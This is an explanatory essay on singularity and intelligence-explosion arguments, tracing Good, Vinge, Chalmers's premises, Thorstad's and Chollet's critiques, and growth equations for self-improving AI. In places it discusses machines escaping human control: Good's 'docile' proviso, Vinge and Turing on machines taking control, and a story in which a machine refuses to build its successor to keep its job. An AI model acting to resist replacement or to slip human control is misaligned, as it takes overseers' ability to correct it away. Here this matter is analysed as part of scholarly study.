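# Singularity arguments and the human-level threshold in artificial intelligence

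## What the singularity argument says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than human begins to drive technical progress, so that progress becomes far faster and earlier expectations about the future no longer apply. The best-known argument for it starts from the premise that designing computers is a kind of thinking. If a machine did this kind of thinking better than its human designers, it could design a better machine than they could, and that machine could design a better one still. After enough rounds, machines would be far more intelligent than people.

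Mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have argued over versions of this idea since the 1950s, using the terms "intelligence explosion" and "singularity", which people often treat as the same thing. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems improving AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. It is one way a singularity could come about. The writer Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word "singularity", also considered others.

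### Von Neumann's remark

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in the way people live. The trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam gives the remark one sentence, which does not mention thinking machines. He reports it in his own words and does not date the conversation, though it must have taken place before von Neumann died in February 1957.

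Both men knew the technical sense of the word. In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity where it grows without bound in finite time. For example, 1/(T − t) grows past any number as the time t approaches T. Exponential growth never does this, since a sum that doubles every year is still finite in any given year. Writers on the subject have often confused the two kinds of growth, and the difference matters when putting the argument into equations.

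### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, brought machines into the argument. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, finds the idea in a paper Good wrote in 1959, but the version most often quoted is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). That paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Most of the rest is a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memory, and the argument about machines takes up only one paragraph.

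Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

The first inference holds by definition. A machine that beats everybody at every intellectual activity also beats everybody at designing machines, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt that such a machine can exist. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow needs an argument. An explosion requires each successor to find further improvements, and if these become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, the gains dwindle. Good does not address this possibility. The philosopher David Chalmers later broke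 the inference into separate premises, and other researchers have written it as a growth equation, in which the outcome depends on how fast the machines' ability grows relative to the difficulty of improving them.

One of the two objections Good answered came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that nobody had any reason to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. The factor of two is a guess, and his reply depends heavily on it. He assumes that engineers could surpass human ability with some extra spending, whereas a critic might expect the cost to climb steeply or the method to stop working.

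The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. So from the start, the argument covered both machines that build their replacements and machines that rebuild themselves.

I. J. Good was unsure whether an ultraintelligent machine would benefit humanity. He took an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but admitted that the value might be negative. He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but might also make people redundant. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention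 that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

A writer for Gizmodo remarked that people who quote this passage nearly always leave out the proviso, along with the paper's opening sentence. Good himself left out the proviso when he repeated the claim in his conclusions. The condition is odd because people are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they need its cooperation before they have any means of securing it.

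### Human level, superintelligence and self-improvement

Later writers mostly say "superintelligence" where Good said "ultraintelligent machine". A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Human-level AI, a weaker notion, matches people across most intellectual tasks. This definition doesn't specify which people or which tasks, so whether a program has reached human level depends on the comparison one picks. A program might match a typical adult at most office work but fall well short of a good specialist in every field, or it might equal the best mathematicians but fail at errands that a teenager manages easily.

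Human level is not a step in Good's argument, because his definition starts far above it. The definition is also stronger than the argument needs. To start the loop, a machine only has to surpass people at designing machines, and it could do that while writing poor poetry or misjudging social situations.

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without using humans as the standard. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) adopt a description of it as optimisation power divided by resources used, where optimisation power is how effectively an agent can bring the world into line with its preferences across many kinds of problem. If two systems achieve the same results, the one that uses fewer resources counts as more intelligent. On this measure, a machine can pass the human range without any particular event marking the moment.

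Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help design more capable successors, which then contribute more to the next round of design, with or without human involvement. This process does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. If each round yields half the gain of the previous one, the systems keep improving forever, but the total gain never exceeds twice the gain from the first round.

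The speed of the loop also depends on what the machines are improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three cases. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms, data and code are enough, with computing hardware roughly fixed. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to improve chip design. A full-stack explosion needs AI to speed up chip production as well. The delays differ widely, because a developer can train a new model much sooner than a manufacturer can build a new chip factory. Good did not make these distinctions, but the time needed to obtain new equipment would presumably have slowed the machine he described.

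### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He first used the word "singularity" in a short opinion piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In it, he adapted the concept from physics, according to Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*. Ten years later he developed the idea in a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center.

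Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, starts with four ways in which technology might produce an intelligence greater than human:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
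- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these is AI in the usual sense. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest problems of development are already solved in humans. He guessed that even in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get the top score on any existing written intelligence test. Good had similarly expected people and machines working closely together to do the best intellectual work until an ultraintelligent machine arrived. Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be safer, but by the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity* he had largely given up that hope, partly because one of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite".

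Vinge argues that once such an intelligence exists, progress will be much more rapid, and he sees no reason why it would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. This extends Good's loop to every kind of superhuman mind. Vinge supports the argument with a comparison from evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, in which each variation is tested in the real world and the failures die. Humans can model the world in their heads and consider what would happen if they acted differently, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

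The comparison explains well why foresight beats blind trial, but it works less well as a forecast. Foresight saves time only where someone has a mental model accurate enough to replace an experiment. Where nobody has such a model, someone still has to run the experiment and wait for the result. How much research requires such experiments is an empirical question that Vinge does not address.

The arrival of superhuman intelligence would lead to what Vinge calls the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He distinguishes this from von Neumann's remark, which he reads as about ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman intellect is essential to the Singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He credits Good with having captured the runaway, but he thinks Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequence,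 which is that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

He also predicted that, along the way, automation would move into higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas would become commonplace in months rather than decades. He thought the decisive step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it.

Vinge also considered what the world would look like if he was wrong. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had both argued against thinking machines, but Vinge wrote more about a possible shortfall in hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants estimated that computers were ten to forty years away from the raw power of a brain. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than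 most scientists believed, and that computers might therefore fall short by a factor of ten billion. If this second minority was right, Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. Computers would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably remember this period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

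### Four claims under one name

Vinge's essay claims that technological progress accelerates, that machines which improve machines will produce runaway improvement, that nobody can predict what comes after, and that humans will lose control of events. A reader can accept or reject each of these claims separately.

Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reports it, requires only that technological progress accelerate, and people could do all the research behind that acceleration. Good's argument is about an intelligence explosion, which he hoped would end with docile machines. Obedient machines could still make discoveries that nobody foresaw, so the future might be unpredictable even if people stayed in control. People could also lose control without an intelligence explosion, if they handed one decision after another to systems about as able as themselves. Muehlhauser quotes Alan Turing as saying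 in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

Different evidence is relevant to each claim. Long records of economic growth or computing power can show whether progress has accelerated, but humans did the inventing during that period, so the records cannot settle whether machines could sustain runaway progress. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are direct evidence on that question, but not on whether the resulting systems would follow instructions.

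Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, proposed a similar classification in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group. He distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which one can date future inventions | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, Alvin Toffler (with a question mark) |
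| Event horizon | Minds better than human will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future beyond it is wholly unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows quickly | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

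Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, is the best-known member of the first school. Since 1999 he has argued that the rate of change in technology and other evolving systems tends to increase exponentially, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. His main example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip. He argues that when one technology nears its limits, people invent another that continues the exponential trend, and he cites many past examples. This generalisation from history does not guarantee that a replacement will appear next time. Kurzweil does use it to predict dates, and the entry on the Singularity at LessWrong, an online forum, gives his predicted year as 2045.

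Yudkowsky observes that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. On the strong event-horizon view, the forecaster is trying to predict what a mind smarter than his own will do. On the strong explosion view, Moore's law is far too slow, because minds running at the speed of transistors would by then be doing the research.

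Vinge fits his place in the table less neatly than Good does. He based his forecast of when superhuman intelligence would arrive on a smooth curve of hardware progress, which is the method of the accelerating-change school. He avoided the conflict by following the curve only up to the threshold. None of the schools is named for the loss of control, because Yudkowsky was sorting views about how change will go, and each of the three could hold whether or not the machines serve people.

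### How the dates have fared

Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. This suggests that he underestimated how hard the engineering would be. It doesn't affect his inference, which is only about what would happen once such a machine existed.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that people in AI had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge named calendar years. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The abstract of the same paper gives a less cautious forecast, that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", or by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly after. The forecast credited to Vinge therefore depends on which passage a reader quotes. As of October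 2026, the 2005–2030 window has a little over four years left.

Vinge kept to his dates but grew more guarded about the event. In a 1997 interview, partly reproduced in More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he gave practically the same window but called the Singularity only "one of the more plausible scenarios", not a certainty. His *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) lists it as the third of several scenarios, alongside one in which hardware trends level out and programmers finally have time to do things properly. Two years later he gave a lecture titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which is listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Popular Science reported that he died on 20 March 2024, when six years of his window remained.

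In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) made a case that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033, within the first third of the century. Much like Vinge, he estimated the brain's processing power and when computers would match it, but he also considered how people might create the software. Vinge had warned that the software would probably involve many false starts, and that thinking machines might not arrive until hardware was well ahead of the brain. Hardware trends can therefore be a much better guide to the earliest plausible date for such a machine than to the latest.

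## The argument from human-level to superhuman machines, premise by premise

Good's inference could be sound even though his dates were wrong. Testing it requires an exact list of its premises. Chalmers (2010) supplied one in *The Singularity*, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails.

He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

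1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Within decades of the first AI, AI+ will follow.
3. Within decades of the first AI+, AI++ will follow.
4. AI++ will therefore exist within centuries.

The argument allows so much time that it doesn't depend on a sudden leap. Chalmers adds to every line the condition that there are no "defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research. If machines lacked the ability to design better ones, that would make a premise false rather than count as a defeater.

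### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers's main argument for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result would be AI. Roger Penrose and others have argued that no computer can do what the brain does. Chalmers replies that the AI need not be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers could build a device that uses them too. John Searle objected that a perfect emulation might still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

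Chalmers also argues from evolution. A blind process produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in this argument. Intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, but anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on one of them, so its evolution here is poor evidence that it evolves easily. In 2012, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his first paper in a second one, *The Singularity*, where he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

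The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary programming and machine learning seem to qualify, because developers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Biological reproduction doesn't, and neither does brain emulation, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent brain. His best argument for the first premise relies on brain emulation, so it gives little direct support to the second. He answers that emulated brains, running on fast hardware or in large groups, would help researchers find an extendible method. The second premise would also fail if human intelligence were the highest possible, or the highest that humans can build, but Chalmers finds neither idea plausible.

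### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's loop. Chalmers lets AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If AI₁ can create an AI₂ that is smarter by at least δ, and each later system can do the same, the sequence eventually reaches AI++.

The argument depends on each machine being able to design a more intelligent one. Chalmers supports this with his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his example of how the thesis might fail, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this case with two others, starting from a designer with an intelligence of 100.

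| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5%, ...) | Gain is 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, ...) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 4 | 146 | 119.9 | 122.3 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133 |
| 100 | about 1.4 million | 121.4 | 167 |
| Ceiling | none | about 121.4 | none |

If each gain is half the previous one, no machine ever gets more than about 21.4% beyond the starting point. The last column shows that shrinking gains do not always impose a ceiling, although doubling the starting level in that sequence takes more than 600 generations. Whether such slow growth matters depends on how long a generation takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general condition for a singularity in the mathematical sense: the gains must add up without limit while the generation times add up to a finite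 total.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each increase must be at least δ. That is correct, but the argument still needs a reason to think that every machine can manage an increase of that size.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed with a parody that the form of the argument can't supply this reason. Suppose we train a superteacher, who surpasses all existing teachers. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Someone who is 10% better at teaching may not produce pupils who are 10% better at it, and the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. AI design may differ on both points, but that claim needs its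 own evidence.

Chalmers needs proportionality to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, gains of 10% per generation would reach it in 49 generations.

### Doing without a single scale of intelligence

Describing a gain as 10% assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that people can measure in both machines and humans. Many researchers doubt this. Chalmers also points out that the choice of scale can decide the outcome, because a measure that grows without limit may barely increase when converted to a logarithmic scale.

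His way out is to replace intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G could be programming ability. Write G(x) for how much of it a system x has, and G′(x) for the highest level of G in any system that x could build. G amplifies itself if two conditions hold:

- People can build a system that has more G than they have, so G′ is greater than G for us.
- Whenever one system in the resulting line has more G than another by some ratio, its G′ is greater by at least the same ratio.

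If people can build a system that is 10% better at programming than they are, that system can build one at least 10% better again, and so on. H is whatever ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning. H can grow more slowly than G, as long as a large enough increase in G always increases H further.

This version shows that programming ability could explode without everything else increasing too. Chalmers's example is happiness, which probably does not rise with design skill. But the ability to create happy systems might, so better designers could still produce more happiness if they chose to. The second condition on G is the proportionality thesis applied to a narrower ability. Researchers can test a program's programming ability more easily than its general intelligence.

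### Three ways the loop could fail

Chalmers divides the possible obstacles into three kinds, structural, correlation and manifestation. A structural obstacle would prevent any capacity from amplifying itself for long. Intelligence might have an upper limit near the human level, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the limit of possible intelligence. Small improvements could also lead to a design that no further small change improves, but designers, unlike evolution, can switch to a very different one.

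He considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle, but argues that a 10% gain would probably lead to breakthroughs that yield more than 10% in the next generation. He suggests that Alan Turing had only slightly more design ability than an average person, yet designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

A correlation obstacle would leave machines that are superb at programming but no better at science, war or making peace. Chalmers calls it an open question how strongly programming ability correlates with these other abilities.

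Manifestation obstacles are the same things he calls defeaters. The machines or their makers might run out of energy or money, decide not to build successors, or stop others from doing so. He considers a lack of will, or active prevention, the most likely reason that an intelligence explosion would not happen. When he raised prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not try it, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to achieve one first.

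### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He argues against the claim that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He called the growth assumptions this claim requires "implausible" in the abstract of a 2022 working paper with the same title, and "undersupported" in the published abstract. He is less cautious in the body of the published paper, where he writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

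Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. Growth rarely keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude, so he thinks a forecast that it will needs very strong evidence to be credible. For example, world population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projection he cites has population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

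This burden is heavier for some forecasts than for others. Thorstad says exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion, because even intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. But Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, so twenty years would be fast enough, and his conclusion could be true without the faster-than-exponential growth that Thorstad finds hardest to believe. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to the recent philosophical criticism, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It maintains that recursive self-improvement could still credibly change what AI systems can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

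Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and cites economists who found that keeping up Moore's law took ever more research effort. He argues that using machines as researchers would not help, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not the researcher. This is a good argument against assuming constant returns. But in an intelligence explosion the researchers also become more numerous and more able, and Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. The disagreement is therefore about which effect is larger, and Thorstad does not measure either here.

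He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the processes in an algorithm but not the rest, the whole can run at most ten times faster. Mining, building factories and generating power could slow hardware improvements in the same way. Yudkowsky had answered an earlier version of this objection in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could only work on computers, the other limits might reduce the speedup in progress to a factor of 50.

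Both examples allow a large increase in speed, but only once. Growth would continue over many generations only if the machines kept finding ways around whatever was slowest at the time. Yudkowsky thinks capable agents often manage this, and cites the continued growth of the world economy. That growth is some evidence for steady exponential growth, but much weaker evidence for acceleration.

Thorstad's fourth reason for doubt is physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, densely packed circuits overheat, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets a ceiling but sees no reason to think humans are near it. His point supports the possibility of AI++ more than it answers Thorstad, who argues that growth will slow on the way.

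Chalmers argues that even if better algorithms ran out, greater speed and numbers could produce a being that achieved in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. The example is less convincing than it looks because the project also had to enrich uranium, which takes time however fast anyone thinks, and because a machine that fast would need the hardware that Thorstad expects to run into limits.

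Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing resources behind it. He cites research that found exponential increases in computing power but only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He notes that the number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, and that few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

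Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go programs are rated on the logarithmic Elo scale, where a 400-point lead always means an expected score ten times the opponent's. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. This objection doesn't apply to the evidence from weather forecasts or oil reservoirs, and Thorstad can fairly ask anyone who claims exponential growth in intelligence what they are measuring. His evidence is also about adding computing power, which a software intelligence explosion would not rely on.

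### Turing and Moore's law as evidence

Thorstad finds the positive arguments for explosive growth too weak to outweigh these doubts. In his view, Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer.

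Chalmers could make the argument about design ability instead of intelligence, as his G and H version allows. But Thorstad replies that Turing's machines may have had no design ability, and that Turing's lead over the average person in designing computers was not small. I. J. Good's loop needs designers whose products are better designers, and the Turing example provides no evidence of such designers.

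Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a more detailed argument. He models the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows as optimisation power (the amount of skilled design effort) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence). An explosion follows if optimisation power rises while recalcitrance stays low. Bostrom suggests several reasons why it might stay low. Researchers could quickly simplify the first brain emulation, give a system more to read, or run it on better hardware. A single software insight might be enough for a large gain, or machines might pass a point where they can apply general reasoning to their own improvement.

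Thorstad thinks the first few of these would bring real but limited gains, and that the last two only restate the hope that an explosion will happen. Drawing on Moore's law, Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as capacity rises. But the research effort needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

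The conclusion that recalcitrance rose holds only if each doubling of hardware adds about the same amount of intelligence. Bostrom defines recalcitrance by the effort per unit rather than per doubling. The effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, but each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before, and a doubling every two years multiplies the total about three million times over those 43 years. The effort per added transistor therefore fell enormously. The assumption that each doubling adds the same amount of intelligence amounts to Thorstad's claim that intelligence lags far behind computing power, so his reading of Moore's law depends on his fifth objection. Bostrom has to assume that intelligence grows roughly in step with hardware, and Thorstad is right that Bostrom has not shown this.

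### Chollet on civilisation as the designer

In 2017 Yudkowsky was answering "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", an essay by François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras. Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for a situation. His examples were that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and that a clever child who grew up in the wild would never acquire language. He also argued that the "no free lunch" theorem proves there is no general intelligence, because it states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems.

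The theorem doesn't support that conclusion because, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected, it concerns random instances of a problem, and the real world is not random. A method that learns from patterns will do better than chance in any world that has patterns. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about bodies and surroundings. A mind needs some experience before it can handle a new situation, but not necessarily so much that progress would be slow.

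Chollet's claim about civilisation is more of a problem for Chalmers. Designing an AI takes a whole society, with its books, computers and accumulated science, rather than a single human, so Chollet concluded that no single AI could design a better one. In Chalmers's notation, AI₀ would be a large research community with all its tools. A machine smarter than any one person may not be a better designer than that community, and if it isn't, the loop does not start with the first AI+.

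Chalmers replies that if culture is essential to intelligence, machines can have it too, by living among other intelligent systems. They could also use the books and tools that people have already made. Yudkowsky goes further and doubts that a machine would need a society. He notes that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, took three days to surpass what people had learned over centuries. He also cites an online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together, as evidence that human minds combine inefficiently.

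The Go example shows that a machine can sometimes do without what a civilisation has learned. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from every result. AI research sometimes gives feedback this quick and clear, but researchers often have to train an expensive system to find out whether an idea works. Chollet also claimed that science progresses linearly even though it constantly improves its own tools. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history, but blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hold back a unified machine.

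### The premise that carries the weight

Most of these disputes concern the third premise, which requires that improvement continue over many generations. Thorstad grants something close to the first premise for the sake of argument, and the second requires only a modest improvement on whatever method produced AI. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

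To test the thesis, researchers would need to measure how much more each generation of AI contributes to the design of the next, and separate this from the effects of extra hardware and human help. General reflection on intelligence is unlikely to settle the question. Economists have a related measure, the returns to research effort (r), which compares the growth of research input with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the returns in software may be high enough for faster-than-exponential growth, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

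A single estimate of the returns may also look high enough when one kind of return is too low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the returns to efficiency from the returns to capability. In its model, with hardware fixed, a software intelligence explosion happens only if the smaller of the two is above 1, so high returns to efficiency could not make up for low returns to capability. Any such estimate also comes from the range of ability that researchers have observed. The returns would have to stay high well beyond that range to support the third premise, for something like the 49 generations in the earlier example.

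## The mathematics of self-improving AI

Researchers have modeled the self-improvement loop with growth equations to study whether gains continue over many generations. These equations differ mainly in how much each improvement helps with the next one and how long the next one takes.

### Doublings that get shorter

The simplest model concerns computing speed. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and human-level AI systems take over designing them. After the first doubling, the AI designers run twice as fast, so they need only one year for the second doubling, half a year for the third, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years, and speed would pass any limit within that time.

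Toby Ord of Oxford University, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits this model to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The series is a simplification. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a model that also includes spending. It has three quantities:

- c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, where the human community alone counts as 1.
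- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which starts at 1.
- R is the yearly spending on AI computers. At R = 1 and starting prices, one year's spending would buy as much capacity as the whole human community has.

Two equations connect them:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

The first means the community grows as fast as the money buys new machines, and the second means a larger community reduces the cost of computing faster. Solomonoff sets a at 0.173, so that the human community alone halves the cost of computing every four years. Once machines have doubled the community, the cost halves every two years.

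With any positive spending, c reaches infinity in finite time. Solomonoff gives 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices let even a small budget buy more each year.

He guessed that hardware equal to 10,000 human brains would cost $100 million by about 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then would lead to the infinity in about 11 years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but still thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in that time. In his equations, however, the community reaches ten times its original size only about 14 months before the infinity and a hundred times only about six weeks before, so his forecast depends on the equations holding almost until they break down.

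According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec showed in 1999 and 2003 that progress slower than steady doubling would also produce an infinity. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design the second, and faster machines need proportionally less time. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the design times are 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 ... years, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the times are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 ... years, and their sum has no limit. A hundred generations would then take about 10 years and a million about 29. For the total time to be finite, speed must grow at least slightly faster than n log n.

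### One equation for three kinds of growth

A more general model describes capability without specifying what the machines are improving:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the AI system's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the starting pace. The power p determines how much a more capable system speeds up its own improvement. If p equals 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so A grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, although A never stops growing. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

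The table shows five cases that all start at A = 1 and at first grow by 10% a year.

| Power p | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 19 years | After 50 years | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 6 | Linear |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 12 | Quadratic |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 148 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 400 | – | Infinite after 20 years |
| 2 | 2.0 | 10 | – | – | Infinite after 10 years |

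After five years the results range only from 1.5 to 2, so anyone with noisy data would struggle to tell the cases apart.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite in this way. A population of bacteria grows exponentially only until it runs short of food, but the exponential equation still describes the early stage well. Similarly, a model with p above 1 may describe an intelligence explosion well for a while and then fail. Human population growth is a historical precedent. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer found that the population's percentage growth over the last million years had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2. The pattern ended when population growth slowed, which was Thorstad's example of acceleration that did not last.

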